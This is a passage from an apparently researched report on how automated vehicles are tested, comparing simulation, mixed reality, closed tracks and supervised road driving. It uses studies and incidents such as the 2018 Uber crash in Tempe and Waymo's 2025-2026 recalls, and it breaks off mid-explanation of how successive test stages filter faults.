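For the 86 conditions passed in simulation, the rule was to run a physical test only if the uncertainty was above the median. The researchers had already run all the physical tests, so they could check what the rule would have missed.

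| Result on the physical track | Selected for a physical test | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean lap | 21 | 40 |
| Left the track and returned | 4 | 0 |
| Left the track for good | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 44 |

The rule cut physical tests by 51% but missed 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper reports the missed severe failures as "just 5%". It doesn't state the denominator, but the 4 missed failures are 4.7% of all 86 conditions. A developer who wants to know what share of severe failures the rule will miss needs the 19% figure.

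Using the median automatically skips about half the tests, so the useful result is how few failures that half contained. Skipping 44 tests at random would have missed about 11 of the 21 severe failures. The car's position in its lane, by contrast, did not help to select tests.

The evidence is still narrow, because DAVE-2 accounted for 16 of the 25 physical failures and Epoch for only one, and all the tests used the same track. Before relying on the method, a developer would have to set the cut-off using one group of tests and check it on another.

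### How mixed reality combines real and virtual data

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of separately trained networks in their miniature-car experiment by running the same driving software in four setups: software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulation, a physical car with simulated sensors (vehicle-in-the-loop, ViL), mixed reality, and a physical car among physical obstacles.

Mixed reality needs the virtual obstacle to appear in the right place from wherever the car happens to be. Motion-capture cameras measured the physical car's position about 100 times a second, and the simulator placed a virtual camera and depth sensor at the same spot. It then drew only the obstacle and left the rest of the picture transparent. For each pixel of the camera image, the software calculated:

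mixed colour = α × virtual colour + (1 − α) × real colour

The opacity α is 1 where the obstacle is solid and 0 where there is no obstacle, so most of the picture stays as the real camera recorded it. In the depth data, the nearer distance replaces the farther one, so a virtual box 1.2 metres away hides a real wall 2 metres away in the same direction.

The researchers checked the alignment by comparing virtual obstacles with physical ones in the same places. They divided the area the two outlines shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. A single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead scored 0.90, but two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres scored 0.29, because small errors matter more at a distance and near the edge of the lens. The method therefore worked best for hazards straight ahead at short range, and a pedestrian entering from the side would be a harder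 case.

### The same software with four different results

The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network trained only on real camera images from the first test room. The modular system detected obstacles with the depth sensor and then planned a path around them. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches of track. In the hard scenario, the first stood on a bend and the second just after it. A third scenario took place in a larger room with a different floor and background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

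| Scenario and driving system | Physical obstacles | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

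For the end-to-end system, the simulator showed failures in the first room that did not occur in reality, and missed real failures in the second. The network had learned from real images of the first room, so simulated images of it were unfamiliar. In the second room, the real background was unfamiliar, and the researchers think that the simulator's unchanging scenery hid this difficulty. A single adjustment, such as assuming that the simulator is always too strict, would therefore not correct its results.

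The end-to-end system still failed all five runs of the hard scenario when it drove a physical car using simulated images, which suggests that the images caused the failures. But the simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. Its turning radius was about 0.8 metres smaller than the physical car's 1.8 metres on left turns, while the difference was only 0.16 metres on right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulated steering was calibrated on right turns.

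Simulation gave false confidence in the modular system in the hard scenario, and the system's structure allowed the researchers to find out why. They bypassed its perception module and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, leaving planning and control unchanged. All eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the largest separation between the physical and simulated paths, measured along their course, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The earlier physical runs had failed because the perception module detected the obstacles too late. In simulation, the depth data were clean enough to prevent this. The same test was impossible on the end-to-end system, which has no separate list of obstacle positions to replace.

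These results come from few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and on the track, a split as uneven as 4 failures against 0 would occur in about one in 13 experiments. For the end-to-end system, a split as uneven as its 5 against 0 would occur in about one in 126. The ViL result, 2 failures in 8 runs, is too small a sample to distinguish ViL from simulation or the track. In the first room, the researchers repeated the physical runs until at least four had succeeded, so "4 of 8" roughly indicates that failure was common but is not a precise failure rate.

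Mixed reality is the most promising of the three substitutes because it matched the physical outcome in every row. However, the modular system's paths in the hard scenario still differed from the physical ones by 0.84 metres. Mixed reality also had an advantage, because nearly all of the camera picture came from the same real room.

The paper calls the runs with physical obstacles "real-world" tests, but they took place indoors on miniature tracks, the first only 4 by 4 metres, with stationary obstacles and artificial light. The experiment compares ways of testing a miniature car, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not show that any of them predicts what a full-size car would do.

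### From simulation to a full-size car on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked whether failures found in simulation recur with a full-size car. They used a Lincoln MKZ running an early-2019 version of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran the tests at GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California, and built a digital twin of part of it from lidar scans and photographs.

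In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The tests differ only in when the pedestrian sets off, how far she walks before stopping and how long she stops. The team simulated 1,294 combinations, and about 2% were unsafe. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which for this car is about 40 centimetres from the front bumper.

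The team then chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1, a near miss |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The paper reports that 62.5% of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and that 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These are percentages of track runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15), not of test cases. Both test cases that were unsafe in simulation produced at least one unsafe track run, as did one of the five that were safe in simulation.

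The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous tests. Picking tests at random would probably have meant many uneventful track runs before the first failure. But the team chose its seven tests deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often the simulator would correctly predict the track result across all 1,294. Safe results in simulation outnumbered unsafe ones by about 50 to 1. If just 2% of the safe tests were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 25 unsafe tests, almost as many as it found.

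Simulation and track results could differ widely. In one test, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation. Two track runs gave similar distances, but in the third the car came within 1.94 metres. In another test, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of this variation arose because the platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended.

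To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the timing recorded on the track. The simulated paths still differed from the track runs about four to six times as much as they differed from one another, so random variation explains only part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the effect of a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to find tests worth running, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

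The causes of the six unsafe runs also differed from those in the miniature-car experiment. Four came from planning, mostly because Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going ahead of her. In a fifth, the software wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. Only one came from perception, which lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second, and that run ended in the collision. Improving the simulated sensors alone would therefore not remove the doubt about every kind of failure.

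*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (2020), by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the motoring association AAA, compares several ways of testing a full-size car in six scenarios with pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. The team used simulation, mixed reality, and a closed track with either real road users or stand-ins such as dummies. Including both kinds of track test is valuable because a dummy is itself a model of a person, and the car may respond to it differently. The paper is an experience report that sets out the advantages and disadvantages of each mode and gives advice on choosing between them. Six scenarios with one car are too few to estimate how often the modes would agree, but the work shows that mixed reality is practical with a full-size car.

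### Do simulators agree with one another?

Simulators that reproduce reality accurately should also agree with one another. Borg and colleagues checked this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) by running the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators that the car industry uses. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent, both in how the car behaved and in which tests ended in safety violations. Where the two simulators disagreed, at least one must have been wrong, but finding out which would have required physical tests.

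Biagiola and colleagues tried to turn such disagreement to advantage. They ran the same lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and called the pair "digital siblings". Their software generated 10,260 tests on winding roads and grouped them by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators:

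combined failure score = failure rate in BeamNG × failure rate in Udacity

If the car fails 80% of the tests in one simulator and none in the other, the score is zero. This reduces false alarms by filtering out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it also makes false confidence more likely. If each simulator independently exposes 80% of the real faults, only 64% of those faults show up in both.

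The combined score predicted failure rates better than either simulator alone in four of six comparisons, which covered three networks with two kinds of images each. With ordinary simulated images, its correlation with the reference results was between 0.57 and 0.71. When the researchers used a neural network to make the images look like real photographs, the correlation fell to between 0.42 and 0.46, which means the combined score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in failure rates between groups of roads.

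However, the reference was a third simulator, the digital twin of the 1:16 Donkey Car, rather than a physical car. Biagiola and colleagues consider the twin faithful because Stocco and colleagues had found matching steering angles in simulation and on the physical track. But that study also found that the cars' paths differed and that failures often did not transfer. The siblings experiment shows that two simulators can help predict a third. This is weaker evidence than predicting a physical car would be, because all three simulators could share the same flaw, such as an idealised camera.

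Developers with large budgets build digital twins of their own vehicles. Biagiola and colleagues name Waabi World, Waymo's Simulation City and Wayve's Infinity Simulator, and note that such a twin can take up to five years to develop. Companies rarely disclose their twins because they provide a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore depend on the developers' own measurements of accuracy, which makes it very important to know what was measured.

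A realism percentage may measure how closely the simulated vehicle's path follows the real one, rather than how often the two pass or fail the same tests. If a simulated truck is 30 centimetres out of position after 30 metres of driving, its developer could call this 99% accuracy, but 30 centimetres can be the difference between a near miss and a collision. An average over ordinary motorway driving would also be a poor guide to accuracy in emergency braking, which may make up a tiny part of the data. The most informative figure would be the number of tests, among those run both ways, that the simulated vehicle passed and the physical vehicle failed, along with an explanation of how the developer chose the tests.

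### What most studies do not measure

An October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely measure whether simulators, small-scale vehicles and full-size vehicles give the same results. From 4,195 publications, they selected 235 that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 222 report some kind of evaluation, but most of the evaluations concern the steps that lead to a test result rather than the result itself.

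| What the researchers compared | Number of studies (of 235) |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor data or what perception detects in them | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle movement, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from two or more of these four groups. Nine of these used three or more, and three used all four. A study that measures only images can show that a simulated street looks more realistic, but not that the car drives differently as a result or that any test result changes from a pass to a fail.

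Those steps do not follow automatically. A developer might spend months improving simulated reflections that the perception software ignores. In another test, a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide whether the car stops before reaching the pedestrian. To find out which errors matter, researchers have to change one at a time and trace its effect on the car's behaviour and the test result, as in the miniature-car test with true obstacle positions. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many of the 235 studies had done this, since a study could use all four kinds of measure without tracing the effects of individual errors.

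Coverage of topics is also uneven. Of the 235 studies, 109 deal with the realism of traffic, roads and scenarios and 105 with perception, but only seven with how the car estimates its own position. Many laboratory tests avoid that problem by locating the car with motion capture or other precise equipment. A car that misjudges its position near tall buildings might therefore pass all of these tests.

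Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of tests that use the same software and pass mark in simulation and on a physical vehicle. Other researchers could then check a simulator against results that its builders had not used to adjust it. This is seldom possible because 188 of the 235 studies report no publicly available code, data or other test material.

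## What do test tracks and public roads reveal, and what do they cost?

A closed track shows how a full-size vehicle handles the hazards that testers think to stage. Public roads add hazards the testers didn't think of, and these occur at their real frequency, but a mistake there can kill a bystander. Developers put a safety driver in the car to prevent this, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down towards a phone. Several failures since then involved objects that a crew could easily set up on a track, such as traffic cones or a school bus, but it was hard to know in advance which arrangements to test.

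### Staging a hazard on a closed track

Mcity, the University of Michigan's track in Ann Arbor, opened in 2015 and cost about $10 million. The 32-acre site has a roundabout, a railway crossing, junctions with traffic lights, and stretches of brick and gravel road. Staff can move the building fronts, and a metal bridge and a tunnel interfere with radar and radio signals. GoMentum Station in Concord, California, where Fremont and colleagues ran their 23 pedestrian tests, uses the old roads of a naval weapons station of about 2,100 acres. It has more room for high-speed driving than Mcity but fewer ready-made city streets.

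To stage the scenario with the parked van, engineers put a real van at the kerb and hide a child dummy behind it on a motorised platform flat enough for a car to drive over. Corrected satellite positioning locates the test car to within a few centimetres. When the car crosses a chosen point, a radio signal starts the platform and the dummy moves into the road. The dummy's covering reflects radar and infrared light roughly as a person does, and its legs may swing, since some perception software uses leg movement to recognise people. If the scenario includes other cars, robots that turn the steering wheel and press the pedals can drive them along a programmed path.

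In tests of emergency braking, a robot can also drive the car under test, so that every approach is nearly identical. When an ADS drives, the approach speed varies. If the dummy always starts moving when the car is 15 metres away, a car at 17 mph has 2 seconds to respond and a car at 10 mph has 3.4 seconds. Although the slower car deserves some credit for its caution, the two results are not directly comparable.

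Light and weather are harder to repeat than positions. Sprinklers can wet a road, but a team can't schedule fog. Low sun occurs on most clear days, but only briefly. At Mcity's latitude, the sun sinks about one degree every five or six minutes near sunset, so a team that needs the sun at a particular height gets only one or two runs before the glare changes.

Time is the other constraint. If a run takes ten minutes, including the drive back to the start, a crew can do 48 in an eight-hour day. At that pace, the 117 urban tests that Feng and colleagues ran at Mcity with virtual traffic would take about two and a half days. The 10,000 simulated runs that importance sampling might need for one scenario would take a crew 208 working days on a track.

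### How a supervised road test works

Uber's programme in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually well documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, examined it in detail after the fatal crash. Much of what follows comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

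The test cars were Volvo SUVs with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras for the automated driving system (ADS). Staff first drove each route by hand to map it, and the ADS would engage only on a mapped route. Uber limited testing to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night.

At first, two people rode in each car. The safety driver sat with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The second person used a laptop to note anything of interest, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car. With a later tablet system, the safety driver could mark a takeover as "Critical" if the situation had been hazardous or "Autonomy" if it had not. Engineers reviewed segments of the recordings afterwards.

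Developers estimate what the ADS would have done without a takeover by simulating the scene from the positions recorded at that moment, with the software still driving. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this for about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. They reported 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and 29 more that would probably have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The second number depends on how the simulated road users react, but leaving it out would omit more than half of the total.

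People are a large part of the cost. The Tempe centre had 40 cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors, according to the NTSB. Assuming each driver costs $60,000 a year to employ, the drivers cost about $15 million a year, or $380,000 per car. At that rate a driver costs about $30 an hour, so at an average of 20 mph each mile costs $1.50 in wages with one driver on board and $3 with two. RAND's 275 million miles would then cost between $410 million and $830 million in wages alone.

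Company accounts give a much higher figure, but for a broader set of activities. In its 2019 filing for a stock-market listing, Uber reported spending $457 million in 2018 on research for self-driving cars and other technology programmes. It had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles by then, so it spent roughly $1.8 million per vehicle. This figure doesn't isolate the cost of road testing, because it includes software development and other projects, and Uber kept its automated cars off public roads for nine months of that year.

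### What only the road supplies

People on public roads behave in ways that test designers have left out. Uber's safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although the software was not designed to account for jaywalking. A simulator that also left out jaywalking would not have revealed the problem.

Public roads also show how often situations occur, which developers need to know to weight their simulated results. The stretch of Mill Avenue where the Tempe crash happened had no pavements, and crash records for the previous ten years showed no pedestrian injuries or deaths there. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on it in 24 hours, though a nearby concert probably inflated the count. Even so, someone relying on the crash records alone could have concluded that pedestrians didn't use the road.

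Other road users also react to the test vehicle. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised a car that had stopped. The rear-end crashes may mean that the cars braked in ways other drivers did not expect, but this can't be confirmed without the cars' mileage and a comparison with human drivers. A robot-driven car on a test track would not reveal such a problem, because it follows a programmed path instead of reacting as a driver would.

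Driving many miles does not guarantee that a developer learns from them. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with test permits to report disengagements, in which the safety driver takes over or the ADS switches itself off. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

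The figures in the ranking are not comparable between companies. The state asked for failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safe operation, so each company had to judge whether a takeover had been necessary. The figures also depend on where the cars drive. If a system needs correcting once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 in a quiet suburb, its owner can improve the score tenfold by moving the cars from downtown to the suburb. The reports covered only testing, so they left out the miles driven by commercial driverless services.

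The Tempe trip took place outside California, but it shows how little a count of disengagements tells us. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the driver took over and re-engaged it ten seconds later. The next disengagement, which would count the same, came when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

An inattentive driver lowers the disengagement count, because someone who isn't watching doesn't intervene. A company that rewards its staff for low counts gives them a reason to wait a little longer before braking. Descriptions of individual disengagements can still help engineers find faults, especially when the same crew drives the same routes with successive software releases.

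### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which was ample time to stop. This is what the software made of her, from the data that NTSB published:

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS took her for | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
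| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere, so the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It then had no record of her movement from which to predict a path, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as a vehicle or bicycle in that lane normally does.

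The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the driver when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

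Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left before impact. By a simple calculation, braking at once under these limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before it hit her. Under the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have slowed by about 16 mph and reached her later, giving her a little more time to get clear.

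The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look down lasted five seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels about 100 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

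Uber had itself removed two safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, after the new tablet made it easier to log events, and said this let it run more test cars. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking.

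A cheaper test on a closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle at night, would probably have exposed the software's changing classifications. Uber already had most of what it needed to stage this scene, because it trained its drivers on a course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. A simulation that fed the planner perfect labels might have missed the fault, because the software could predict a crossing from a person's movement as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. These judgements about the two tests are inferences, not findings of the investigation.

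Uber later simulated the crash with a newer software version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This confirmed that the fix worked, but only for a case Uber's engineers already knew about.

### Why watching is harder than driving

The Tempe driver had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable.

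Psychologists had measured the effect long before. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to carry out several tasks of a simulated flight while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, and 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

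This makes the danger of a road test hard to predict from the quality of the software. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and the safety driver misses 1% of these errors. A later version makes one every 10,000 miles, but the driver, now used to uneventful shifts, misses 10%. In both cases, an uncorrected error occurs once every 100,000 miles.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not always prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 76 people on a test track in a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car ahead moved aside and revealed an obstacle. Despite reminders to supervise, 21 of the 76 crashed into it while looking at it. Trained safety drivers may do better, but a camera that tracks their gaze cannot show whether they expect the car to stop by itself.

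When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the maximum driving time per shift from 10 hours to 4. At first it confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so it had very little road to learn from.

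### Cruise and what happens after the stop

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, whose analysis accompanied a 2024 inquiry by Cruise's lawyers, found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after a side impact.

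Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without the recall, a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a test programme of a million miles would have had only about a 10% chance of encountering one. If it had, a safety driver would very probably have kept the car from moving, so the test might still not have revealed the fault.

A simulator could have staged the double collision if someone had thought of it. But testers often end a run at the first contact, and this fault occurred after that. Chance and colleagues found that simulated runs are also less repeatable after a collision. A slow track test with a dummy already under the car would have been simpler, though it would have tested only whether the car moves off with someone beneath it.

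Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 concerned another fault that appeared after the car had stopped. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would drive on before the bus had finished its stop. A school bus and its stop arm are easy to bring to a track, but the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.

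Waymo updated the software, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations came after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The inquiry may show whether the new violations have the same cause as the old ones.

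Waymo's flood recall in May 2026 looks easier to have prevented. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. If this description is complete, the error was in the response rather than the detection, and a simulator would have needed only a lane marked as flooded to expose it, not realistic water. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as a temporary measure, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

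Some faults appear only when many cars are operating at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that the power cut had caused a spike in requests. A single car tested at a dark light on a track would probably have passed. To find the problem in advance, testers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars and the remote workers handling their requests.

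### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also runs trials on closed courses as part of its process for expanding. Within six months of the first public rides, its driverless cars were entering roadworks.

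| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates its software and resumes freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more events in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
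| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, with no final remedy yet |

Waymo gives its own account of the spring events and their causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

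The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which puts the new recall at 4,488 vehicles. On November 5, three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo says none of the autumn events in closed lanes resulted in a collision or injury. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering active work zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

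A crew can lay out cones and a ramp-closure sign on any large track, so a staged test could easily have revealed the simplest of these failures. The problem of priorities would show up only if the closure coincided with a second hazard, such as a slow lorry in the open lane. Ten cone layouts, ten sign positions, ten other hazards and five kinds of light make 5,000 combinations. At ten minutes a run, a track crew would need 104 eight-hour days to test them all, while 100 computers could simulate them in about four hours at five minutes each. Simulated cones would still have to look enough like real ones, at night and at 65 mph, to test whether the car recognises the closure.

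After May, Waymo also had recordings of 13 real events that it could replay. Either the repaired software still failed on similar closures, or the autumn closures differed from those used to check the repair. Waymo describes the circumstances behind the new recall as unusual, which fits the second explanation better but does not prove it.

Supervised driving may have missed the fault simply because a safety driver who sees the car heading for a row of cones rightly takes over, so the company records a disengagement instead of the incident a driverless car would have had. The events were also rare. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week on all roads, so eleven events in 40 days is about one per 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but a small test fleet could still go a long time without one. When the software does misread a closure, every car that passes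 can make the same mistake, as happened at Burlingame.

On November 6 a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but specifically when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The update may have been too narrow to cover this situation. Two patrol cars and a long straight track would be enough to test whether it was.

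The other recall of November 19 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. To reveal this problem, a track test would have had to block the car's view of the officer partway through, and a simulator would have had to withhold the officer's position from the planner while the view was blocked.

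## Why is public-road testing usually left until late?

Public-road testing usually comes late because a mistake there can hurt people who never agreed to take part, and because simulators and tracks can expose many faults before the vehicle drives among the public. Other common arguments concern cost, repeatability, rare events and the need for a working vehicle. These other arguments are good reasons to run most tests off public roads, but weaker reasons to delay road testing.

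When public-road testing starts also depends on who is driving. Developers send out sensor-equipped cars with human drivers at the start, let the software drive under supervision fairly early, and remove the safety driver last. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, began in 2009 and had driven 140,000 miles with people at the wheel by October 2010. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public ten years later.

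### The usual arguments for waiting

Staff at a test track know what the car might do and have accepted the risk, unlike a cyclist in the next lane. Learner drivers also practise among strangers, with an instructor beside them, so lack of consent does not rule out road testing altogether, only avoidable risk. Faults that a dummy on a track would expose should therefore be found there, before the car is tested near pedestrians. A software fault is also present in every car in the fleet, whereas a learner's bad habits affect only one car.

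Cost is a reason to stage rare hazards off public roads, but hardly a reason to avoid ordinary traffic. Wages, estimated from Uber's staffing, come to $1.50 to $3 a mile, so each encounter with a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 miles costs $15,000 to $30,000. A five-minute simulated run costs about 8 cents if the computer costs $1 an hour. But on a city street with five junctions a mile, each junction with real traffic costs only 30 to 60 cents in wages, and no track crew could stage one for that little.

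Repeatability matters when an engineer has to trace a fault. If a car brakes on a street for no visible reason, the engineer can't make the traffic do the same thing again, but can replay the recording. This works well if the fault lies in perception, because the software receives the same images. It works less well if the diagnosis depends on how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. So a developer should have good recording equipment and a replay simulator before going on the road, but need not have finished all the simulated tests.

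Developers hold off on public-road testing because the car is most dangerous early in development, when it still makes many mistakes. If safety were not a concern, it would make sense to test on the road early, because failures become rare as the software matures. At 100 miles a day, a car that errs every 10 miles produces ten failures daily, while one that errs every 100,000 miles takes almost three years to produce one.

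Finally, an ADS cannot drive down a street until its sensors, computer, steering and brakes work together. Klüner and colleagues consider full-size tests impractical to run early or often, but a company can make them easier by fitting sensors to a production car and starting with open-source driving software. Some faults, such as a loose connector or a late message between two computers, exist only in the assembled vehicle, which is a reason to build one early and drive it on a track.

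### How filtering works, and when it fails

Suppose a new ADS has 200 dangerous faults (these figures are invented). Simulation finds 80% of them, and the developer repairs those 160. Track testing finds half of the remaining 40, so 20 faults reach the road.

Suppose also that each fault causes an error once in 10,000 miles, and that the safety driver fails to correct one error in 100. With all 200 faults, a road test of 100,000 miles would produce 2,000 errors, 20 of them uncorrected. With 20 faults, it would produce 200 errors, two of them uncorrected. Drivers watch less closely when errors are rare, so the real reduction would be smaller. Even if they missed one error in 20, the filtered software would cause 10 uncorrected errors, half as many as with all 200 faults.

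In general, the number of faults that reach the road is:

N × (1 − s) × (1 − t)

N is the number of faults at the start, s is the share that simulation finds, and t is the share the track finds *among those that simulation missed*. Developers cannot read t off the track's overall success rate. Suppose the track, used alone on the original software, would find 100 of the 200 faults. The result depends on which 100 they are:

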